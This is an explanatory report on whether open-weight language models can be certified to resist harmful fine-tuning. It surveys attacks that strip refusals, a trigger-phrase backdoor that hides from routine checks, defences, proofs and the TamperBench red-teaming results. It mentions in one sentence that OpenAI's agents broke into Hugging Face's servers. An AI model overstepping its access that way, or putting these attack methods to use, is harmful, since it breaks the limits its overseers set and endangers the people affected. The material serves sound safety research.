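# Certifying that AI models resist harmful fine-tuning before release

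## What is harmful fine-tuning, and why would anyone certify a defence against it?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes an AI model comply with harmful requests or gain dangerous abilities, whether deliberately or as a side effect of ordinary work. It mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with weapons, malware or fraud, but anyone who can train a model further can often remove that behaviour cheaply. To certify a defence, a body other than the developer would check, before release, how much tampering the model's safeguards withstand, and vouch for the result.

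### Weights, refusals and further training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The numbers that determine its behaviour are called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge, and WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A training program adjusts the weights automatically. It gives the model an example text, calculates how probable the model rated it, shifts the weights slightly to make the text more probable, and repeats this many times.

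Developers usually begin by training a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage gives the model its knowledge, including any dangerous knowledge in the text, but doesn't teach it to refuse requests consistently. Developers teach refusal later by training the model on example answers written by people, some of which decline harmful requests. People also compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. This later training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place.

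A customer who fine-tunes the finished model runs the same kind of operation again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, express it as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

θ stands for the weights of the released model, and each of the m training examples consists of standing instructions s, a user's message u and a desired answer a. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the desired answers as probable as possible. No term in the sum rewards keeping the old refusals, so the model keeps them only if training on the new examples happens not to change them.

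Researchers disagree about why a model's safeguards are so easy to disturb. Qi and colleagues suspected that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model, and that new training either overwrites them or pulls the model towards helpfulness at the expense of safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists later explanations, including a few outlying examples that pull against the safety training, over-aggressive training settings, and the mathematical shape of the region around the safe weights. The paper itself proposes that refusal depends on a routing mechanism on the output side of the model, which fine-tuning disrupts. Until researchers settle this, an auditor has to measure a model's resistance and cannot infer it from the design.

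### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

Qi and colleagues provided the early evidence for both kinds of damage. They studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its own servers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released for download. Their test set contained 330 harmful instructions, thirty in each of eleven categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers with the worst grade.

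| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples without openly harmful content, written to weaken refusals (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
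| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ between rows because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 and undid safety training that had used thousands or millions of examples. The altered models also answered harmful requests that were not in the new data.

The last two rows show accidental loss of safety. Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets for making models more useful, and one pass through either was enough to weaken refusals in both models. The damage is much smaller than in the deliberate cases, but an honest customer has little reason to look for it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and ends up with a tutor that answers questions it should refuse. Refusals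 weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a good average score could hide a bad result in one of them.

Later work has confirmed this accidental safety loss in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Both models are small, and the paper proposes a defence that looks better when the baseline is worse, but the effect is in the same direction as in the 2023 work. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses. An attacker could therefore pick harmless-looking data for the damage it does, a possibility Qi and colleagues had already raised. This makes the distinction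 between accident and attack less clear than the table suggests.

### Two routes to a changed model

What a developer can do about any of this depends on who holds the weights.

With a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and hosts the altered model on its own servers without releasing the weights. The provider can therefore inspect the data, reject the job, mix in safety examples, test the result, monitor how people use it and close the account. Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in several of these controls in 2023. None of their 100 openly harmful examples triggered OpenAI's screening of training data. Their GPT-4 grader flagged all 100, which showed that better screening was possible, but it and every other filter they tried missed the ten disguised examples. Mixing in 100 safety examples cut the harmfulness rate after the 100-example attack from 91.8%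 to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. They also trained a model to respond to a hidden trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the plain test instructions, which would have looked acceptable in a routine check, but 63.3% when the phrase was added. They told OpenAI about the attacks before publication, and its service may have changed considerably since. Even if these controls miss a harmful model, the provider can switch it off once it is found.

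Developers permanently lose several controls over a model when they release its weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these as monitoring use, controlling access, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and withdrawing the model. A developer can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies still work. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but AISI says anyone who has them can often reverse it easily.

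The same freedom is why people want open weights. Users can run a model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change. Removing refusals can even help defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

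### The Financial Times and Alice tests

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, showed how easily a model's safeguards can now be removed. The FT used freely available software to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 complied with requests about a chemical attack, the theft of payment-card data and child sexual abuse.

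The ten-minute figure applies only to Llama 3.3. The article gives no removal time for Gemma 3, and the claim that Gemma 4 lost its safeguards within 90 minutes of release comes from the software's author. The article also doesn't assess whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone do harm. The tests are therefore good evidence that refusals disappear quickly, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are without them.

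They also did not involve fine-tuning in the strict sense. WXXI News describes the method as altering the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse, and thousands of models changed this way are already in circulation. A certificate that covered only further training on new examples would not cover this kind of tampering or jailbreaks, in which a user gets past the safeguards through the wording of a prompt without changing the weights. The security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in a week, CBS News reports.

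### How soon dangerous abilities become downloadable

Removing the refusals from a weak model does limited harm. The potential harm grows with the model's capabilities, so it matters how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cyber abilities. Barry made this estimate for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by placing GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on an index of cyber performance and finding when closed models had reached the same level. AISI's July estimate, based on GLM-5.3's predecessor, was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an estimate from October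 2025.

These figures are rough. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to nine months as chip controls tighten and American developers make their models harder to copy. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

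Even so, a lag of this size gives a regulator months, probably not years, between a dangerous ability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download. Some dangerous abilities are already in downloadable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

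Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the model's weights in early November 2026. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives their size as about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. Either size is too large for practically any single home computer. Hardware therefore adds to the cost of tampering, at least for the largest models, but it does little to stop a company or a well-funded group that can rent the machines.

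### Standards, tests, audits, certificates and licences

Certification takes its terms from older industries, and a fire door can illustrate them. A standard is a written requirement, such as that the door must hold back a fire for thirty minutes. A test is a procedure that produces a measurement, such as putting the door in a furnace and timing how long it holds. An audit is an independent examination of whether the maker meets the standard, and it may cover records and production as well as test results. A certificate is the resulting statement, by a body other than the maker, that the product met a stated requirement under stated tests. A licence is permission from an authority to do something otherwise forbidden, such as opening the building to the public. A certificate is a condition of release only if a rule requires it.

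In software, "licence" also means the terms on which an owner lets others use a product. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a licence of this kind, which allows users to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The comparison with fire doors fails in one respect, because a person, unlike a fire, can search for weaknesses. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can try one method after another on a private copy until something works.

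This is also why the usual safety test is of little help here. It gives the released model harmful requests and counts the refusals, so it measures the behaviour that tampering removes. In the 2023 experiments, both models started with harmfulness rates close to zero, but after fine-tuning on the same ten examples, one reached 50.0% and the other 88.8%. Nothing in the starting scores predicted this difference. A refusal also looks the same whether or not the model could have given a dangerous answer, so a high refusal score does not show what the model can do once it stops refusing.

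In its reply to the Financial Times, Google called the removal of safeguards a known challenge for all open models and said it had run rigorous internal evaluations before launch. Those evaluations could not have shown how Gemma would behave after tampering unless they included altered copies. To find that out, the developer or an auditor has to fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. This is a worst-case fine-tuning test. For an open-weight model, it has to happen before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

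## What would a certificate have to claim, and could the claim be proved?

An auditor can fine-tune a model to be as dangerous as possible and measure the result, but a certificate has to specify which results are acceptable. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that such a requirement could use: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability. It calls a model that meets these conditions "immunized".

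### The four conditions

Resistance is the central one. Write M* for the protected model, M*ₜ for the same model after an attacker has run t steps of training, and D for the attacker's harmful dataset. A function f scores how harmful the model is, for instance with a classifier that detects toxic text, and φ is the highest score the defender will accept. A model has strong resistance if

$$f(M^*_t, D) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

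which means that no amount of training makes it harmful. It has weak resistance if

$$f(M^*_t, D) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

where T is the number of steps the attacker can afford. The paper's own formula for strong resistance also runs only up to T, but the accompanying text describes protection against an unlimited number of steps.

The choice of the threshold φ matters as much as that of T. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues suggest setting φ to the harmfulness of the original model before any attack. They also mention a looser threshold, which requires only that the protected model be less harmful than an unprotected one after the same attack, but they do not consider meeting it a real defence. A certificate with the looser threshold could be true of a model that answers most harmful requests.

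Stability rules out achieving resistance by ruining the model. The protected model has to perform about as well as the unprotected one on harmless tasks, and it should not become easier to jailbreak. Generalization means that the defence holds against harmful data the defender never used. This data can come from the same field as the defender's, such as other examples of toxic text, or from a different field, which is harder to defend against. Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning still works in roughly the usual number of steps. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that cannot learn anything also cannot learn to do harm. But they warn that people with innocent purposes would want to undo a defence that blocks all fine-tuning.

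Generalization is probably the hardest condition to certify, since an auditor cannot know what data an attacker will use. The framework also covers only training on example answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for some outputs over others, and direct editing of the weights, the method the Financial Times used on Llama 3.3.

### Three claims a certificate could make

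The conditions do not specify what f should measure, so a certificate could claim that refusals persist, that dangerous knowledge is absent and hard to restore, or that the model stays below a danger threshold even after worst-case fine-tuning. A model can meet one of these claims and fail the others.

If the claim is that refusals persist, f is something like the harmfulness rate in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. The auditor fine-tunes the model within the attacker budget, gives it harmful requests and counts how many it answers. This claim is the easiest to test but the least informative about harm, because a model that still refuses may contain harmful information that a jailbreak could extract.

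A certificate could also claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge at release and that this knowledge would be hard to restore. Developers can try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, or use unlearning methods to remove what the model has learned from it. Here f is a score on a test of dangerous knowledge, commonly WMDP-bio, the biology part of a benchmark that uses questions as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. An ordinary test before release can support only the claim that the knowledge is missing, not that it would be hard to restore. A low score is also only indirect evidence about whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

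A regulator presumably cares most about whether the altered model could cause serious harm. For that claim, φ is a level of dangerous ability, and f is the highest level the auditor can get from the model after fine-tuning it to be dangerous. A weak model satisfies the claim without any safeguards. A failed attempt doesn't prove that nobody could make the model dangerous, because f depends on the auditor's effort, and someone with better data or a newer method may get further. The certificate therefore has to state the budget and date of the test.

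### Why training steps are a poor unit

Researchers usually state resistance as a number of training steps, but converting that number into money shows how little effort it can represent.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and an attack of 1,000 steps, each of which processes 8 sequences of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The attack processes 1,000 × 8 × 512 ≈ 4.1 million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6 operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. That gives

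$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.1 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}$$

One GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI training, would need about eight minutes if it sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the attack costs about $0.40. The same assumptions give these figures for other attacks on the model:

| Attack | Operations | Time on one GPU | Cost |
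|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps of 8 × 512 tokens | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 minutes | $0.12 |
| 1,000 steps of 8 × 512 tokens | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 8 minutes | $0.41 |
| 10,000 steps of 8 × 512 tokens | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 82 minutes | $4.10 |
| 1,000 steps of 128 × 4,096 tokens | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 17.5 hours | $52 |

The second and fourth attacks have the same number of steps but differ in cost by a factor of 128. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for tamper resistance, repeats an observation that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. If the steps are the small ones in the table, the number reported in the papers costs a few dollars to run, and the number found by outside testers costs a few cents.

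The number of steps also depends on settings that the attacker can choose freely, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one protected model at different learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model had not regained its biology knowledge when the run ended at 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, it regained that knowledge in about 66 steps.

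These estimates cover only the computing for each run and leave out data, skill and failed attempts. They assume that the GPU is busy throughout and that the training fits in its memory. If it does not fit, renting two GPUs for half as long would cost about the same. Even if the estimates are ten times too low, 1,000 small steps would cost about $4. A hundred runs of 1,000 small steps would cost about $41, so failed attempts add little. Data can be a real obstacle. Ten examples were enough to weaken refusals in 2023, but ten are unlikely to teach a model biology it never learned, and Rosati, Wehner and colleagues note that datasets for harms such as fraud are hard to find. A week of a competent engineer's time would cost far more than any run in the table.

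A useful certificate would state the whole attacker budget: the total operations over all attempts, the amount and kind of data, and the skill of the attackers. There is no settled standard for this yet. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16 unsolved problems in areas that include evaluation.

### How curvature slows training

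A proof could cover every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has tried, whereas a test shows only that particular attacks failed. Most attempts at a proof start from the mathematics of gradient descent, the basic method behind fine-tuning. At each step, the training program calculates the direction in which the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises fastest, then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

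The speed of this process depends on how the loss curves. Imagine a model with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}\, x^2 + \sigma_{\min}\, y^2\right)$$

which is lowest where both weights are zero. It curves steeply along x and gently along y. If the learning rate exceeds 2/σ_max, x overshoots zero by more at every step and training breaks down. At a learning rate of 1/σ_max, x reaches zero in a single step, but y loses only a fraction σ_min/σ_max of its value. The steep direction limits the learning rate, and the gentle direction then takes a long time.

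The ratio κ = σ_max/σ_min is the condition number. If κ is 10, y falls to a little over a third of its starting value in ten steps. If κ is 1,000, the same progress takes a thousand steps. In a real model, a huge matrix called the Hessian describes the curvature. Its singular values measure how strongly it stretches in different directions, and the largest and smallest correspond to σ_max and σ_min. If a developer could make κ very large for harmful training and keep it small for everything else, the model would learn harm slowly.

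Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned this idea into a precise definition for linear models. Their starting point is a standard result for losses with a single bowl-shaped minimum:

$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2$$

Here w₀ is the starting weights, wₜ the weights after t steps, and w* the best weights for the task. In their setting, the released model uses a matrix θ to turn each input into features, and the attacker keeps θ fixed and trains only a new final layer. The Hessian is then θᵀKθ, where K describes the directions in which the attacker's data vary most. The developer chooses θ but not K. A model is immunized if its θ makes κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw inputs, makes κ no larger for the original task, and preserves performance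 on the original task. These requirements closely resemble resistance, trainability and stability.

Zheng and colleagues give a training method that pushes the two condition numbers apart, and report that it also works on nonlinear image models, which the theory does not cover. They also find that immunization is impossible when the harmful data and the original data vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, because no θ can then make κ large for one task and small for the other. Dangerous and ordinary biology might be close to that case, but we cannot tell from a result about linear models.

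Another weakness of the definition as a basis for certification is that it compares training on the immunized features with training on the raw inputs, which an attacker in this linear setting can use instead. The equivalent for a large language model is to discard what the model has learned and train from scratch, so any remaining protection comes from the expense of doing that.

### Steep slopes and plateaus

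Another problem is that the standard result guarantees a minimum training speed, whereas a certificate needs to guarantee a maximum. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, arguing that a large condition number is necessary for slow training but does not ensure it.

The two-weight example shows why. Suppose both weights start at 1 and κ is 1,000. The first step removes about 99.9% of the loss, because nearly all of it comes from x. The second weight still needs thousands of steps to get close to zero, but an attacker who cares only about the loss doesn't need to wait for that.

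Nguyen and colleagues derive bounds in the direction that a certificate needs. For small learning rates, their result has roughly the form

$$L(\theta_t) - L^* \;\ge\; \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\left(L(\theta_0)-L^*\right) \;-\; c\sum_{i<t}\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t-1-i}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

The left side is the harmful loss the attacker still has to remove after t steps. L* is the lowest possible loss, and c depends on the learning rate. On the right side, the first term shrinks slowly when κ is large. The second term subtracts something at every step, and more where the slope ∇L is steep. To keep the attacker far from the goal, the developer needs both a large κ and a gentle slope around the released weights. Nguyen and colleagues call such a region a plateau.

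Their experiments partly support this. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, after which a moderation model flagged 23.94% of the ordinary model's answers to malicious prompts. Enlarging the condition number alone reduced this to 20.13%, creating a plateau alone to 10.40%, and both together to 3.72%. But how much each part contributes seems to depend on the data. When the harmless data were SST2, a collection of film-review sentences, enlarging the condition number alone reduced the rate from 36.29% to 12.49%, and adding the plateau reduced it only to 11.16%.

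The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step. Language models do not have bowl-shaped losses, and attackers normally train on small batches. The inequality also allows the protection to weaken as the attacker takes more steps. An attacker with full control of the training and purely harmful data raised the protected model's harmful score from 1.00% after five passes through the data to 52.50% after a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

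### What a knowing attacker can undo

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, published in February 2026, examines how far a developer could slow training by adding curvature. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues treat many existing defences as ways of controlling how fast training converges. They built their own defence, SpecDef, which multiplies certain singular values in the weights by a large factor and compensates elsewhere so that the model's answers barely change. When the factor was large enough, ordinary fine-tuning broke down at every learning rate they tried.

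They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, and the same holds for a broad class of methods that slow convergence. The work this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Using a model k times larger, the attacker can reduce the defender's factor to its k-th root. A factor of one billion falls to 1,000 when k is 3, and to about 178 when k is 4. A moderate increase in model size can therefore offset a thousandfold increase in the factor.

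In a trial on a small model of 360 million parameters, undoing factors of 100,000, one million and ten million required making the model roughly four, six and ten times larger. Undoing the largest factor raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. With that slowdown, an attack that cost $0.40 would cost a little over $1. The theorem rests on technical assumptions about the model's components, and the trial was small. According to the paper, SpecDef also makes no attempt to hide its changes and is not secure against someone who knows about them.

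Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore distinguish between a safety regime and a security regime. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the defence, so a proof that ordinary training will be slow is worth having. A defence with such a proof could protect the company whose school tutor would otherwise lose its refusals by accident. In the security regime, a motivated attacker adapts, and defences that rely only on slow convergence offer little protection if the attacker has enough money. SpecDef has a serious drawback even in the safety regime, because it also blocks harmless training and so fails the trainability condition.

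### Missing knowledge can return quickly

Removing dangerous knowledge might avoid this problem, since an attacker cannot uncover knowledge the model lacks. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the absence of this knowledge at release guarantees that it can be recovered only slowly. They measured absence by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help predict another.

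The counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. It takes an input x, either +1 or −1, and outputs a × x. The harmful task is to output x itself, and the developer releases the model with a = 0. Every output is then zero and reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², its slope at a = 0 is −1, and one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1. The model now performs the harmful task perfectly. Recovery took one step despite zero information at release, so a proof that relies on the information measure alone cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one step.

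Real models are far more complicated, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found a related effect in two of them. Both have 6.9 billion parameters and come from the Deep Ignorance project, which filtered dangerous biology out of one model's training data and left it in the other's. After 293 steps of training on biology questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%, which looks like resistance. The researchers then rewrote the filtered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which took almost no resources and left its answers unchanged. After the same training, the rewritten model reached 69.3%. A similar rewrite made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one in its original form.

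The paper concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. The evidence for this is limited to three runs of each attack with a small budget. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model still scored 54.0% against the unfiltered model's 60.0%, although results varied enough between runs that this gap may not be real. The paper also says that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. For certification, the slowed unfiltered model may be the more worrying result, because a developer could make an unprotected model look resistant on a fixed test without removing any knowledge from it.

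Proof remains possible in a narrower sense. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define a mathematical certificate as a lower limit on the number of steps that any attack in a stated family needs. If the family contains one attack, the guarantee covers only that attack. They say that earlier work, including a July 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, gives guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack. An auditor could rely on such a proof, but would have to check whether real attackers fit the assumptions and count any preparation the attacker does before the first step.

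### The price of using another model

However strong a defence is, the protection it adds is also limited by the attacker's alternatives. An attacker who wants a dangerous model need not care which one, and will not put more money or effort into breaking the defence than it would take to get the same ability elsewhere.

An attacker could instead train a model from scratch. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10²³ operations, or $1.5 million at the same speed and price as before. This is more than three million times the cost of the 1,000-step attack, so in principle a defence could make the attack far more expensive before training from scratch became the cheaper option. Strong resistance, taken literally, is unattainable, because someone who holds the weights can overwrite all of them and start again, and with unlimited steps will eventually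 succeed. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford this and leave them to controls on computing power. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also exclude them, along with attackers who distil the model by training a new one on its outputs. Distillation may be much cheaper than training from scratch.

An attacker's easiest alternative to the certified model is usually another open-weight model with equal abilities and weaker safeguards. If one exists, the attacker can fine-tune it with no more effort than an ordinary attack takes. The certified model's resistance then adds almost nothing to the total effort required, so even an accurate certificate can prevent no harm.

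This argument is strong where good substitutes exist, but weaker for a model that is ahead of the others. Suppose a developer released the weights of one of today's best closed models with a working defence. By Barry's estimate, an attacker who switched to an existing open-weight model would be using one that was six to seven months behind in cyber abilities. The defence would be useful until an equally capable unprotected model appeared, which might also take about six to seven months. A certificate for such a model would need an expiry date, or at least a review whenever a comparable model came out.

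The argument also does not apply to accidental loss of safety. A company that builds a tutor for schoolchildren is not looking for a more dangerous model, and it benefits from a resistant one regardless of which other models are available for download.

How much one developer's certificate does to prevent deliberate misuse depends on what other developers release. If a rule covered every capable open-weight model, attackers would have no easy substitute, so each defence would prevent more misuse. Attackers could still turn to the most capable model outside the rule if it covered only some.

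## How can an auditor test an open-weight model?

An auditor can test an open-weight model by attacking it. The auditor fixes a budget, chooses which types of tampering to try, searches for the settings that do the most damage, and measures how harmful and how capable the altered copies are. The worst result is the one that matters for a certificate. *TamperBench* followed these steps for 21 open-weight models, mainly to test whether the models still refused harmful requests after tampering. OpenAI's August 2025 test of its gpt-oss models addressed the harder question of whether an altered copy could cross a danger threshold, and assumed an attacker with far more resources.

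### Budget and classes of tampering

The attacker in *TamperBench* has full access to the weights and 1,350 training examples. Training lasts between 16 and 1,024 steps, and each step on one GPU processes 16 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, so the longest run covers at most 34 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that run takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the speed and price assumed earlier, it costs about $3.40, which many hobbyists could afford.

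Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attack budget. The researchers also tried a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, this attack brought the model Qwen3-8B to 0.56. A defence called Booster, tuned against the weakened attack, cut that to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence they tuned kept any model below 0.82. A certificate that said only "resists harmful fine-tuning" could be based on the weakened attack and omit the full-strength result.

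The benchmark covers nine threats. Two use harmless fine-tuning to measure accidental loss of safety. Six use harmful data: training all the weights, training a small add-on to them (LoRA), training in French, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training with jailbreak wording. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights. One kind of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful training of all the weights averaged 0.82, so an auditor who tried only that would usually have missed the worst case, but the average difference was small.

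### Searching over settings

An attack that fails at one learning rate may work at another, so a single run per class of attack is weak evidence that a model resists it. *TamperBench* ran 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack. A search program chose the learning rate, the number of steps and a few other settings for each trial based on the results of earlier ones. For the attack on internal representations, *TamperBench* used settings from earlier research instead of searching, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

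Training for 40 trials of eight attacks on one 8-billion-parameter model would cost at most about $1,100. Measuring the altered copies costs extra, but the total is small for a company that can afford to develop a model.

An auditor could improve the search by taking general ability into account from the start. The program looked only for the highest harmfulness score, and the researchers later discarded copies that had lost too much general ability. Some trials therefore tested settings that wrecked the model, and the search might have missed a more harmful copy that was still capable. But the highest of 40 noisy scores is also probably a little too high, and testing the winning copy again on new prompts would reduce that error.

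### Measuring harmfulness and retained ability

The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with an automated grader. For each answer, the grader records whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, both from 1 to 5. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing} - 2}{8}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of the time and averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.85, which matches the reported average.

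A weak model can score lower than a more capable one even if its safeguards are no stronger. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused almost equally often (12% and 10%, respectively). The smaller model gave worse answers. An auditor who wants to know whether refusals persist should therefore report the refusal rate separately. A model can also score high with answers that are specific and convincing but wrong.

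Harmful training can also damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but gives no useful help. The most harmful copy of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning, chosen regardless of ability, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, down from 59% before the training. Guessing would score about 10%, since the questions have ten options. To exclude such copies, *TamperBench* counts an attack only if the MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than 10% of its original value.

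The cap is a judgement about what an attacker would tolerate, and raising it to 20% increased the harmfulness scores further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The cap is also hard to apply precisely, because the researchers used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points for a model that scores 45%. The cap allows that model to lose only 4.5 points, so chance could decide whether a borderline copy counts.

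General ability is an imperfect guide to dangerous ability. In most cases where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding and following instructions also fell. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not track changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. An auditor concerned about biological weapons would need to test biology skills directly.

### Every model failed

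The worst case within the cap exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences that other researchers had built in before release. Most did no better than the original, whose worst case was 0.88. One defence, CRL, had a worst case of 0.87, although it reduced the average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Another, TAR, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. It scored lower partly because it often ignored the required answer format, but it also got more answers wrong.

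The ability cap does not detect this loss, because it compares each attacked copy with the defended model as it was before the attack. An auditor also has to compare the defended model with the undefended original, because otherwise a developer could ruin a model before the test and still pass.

The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. None withstood the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and average harmfulness after malicious tampering still reached at least 0.70.

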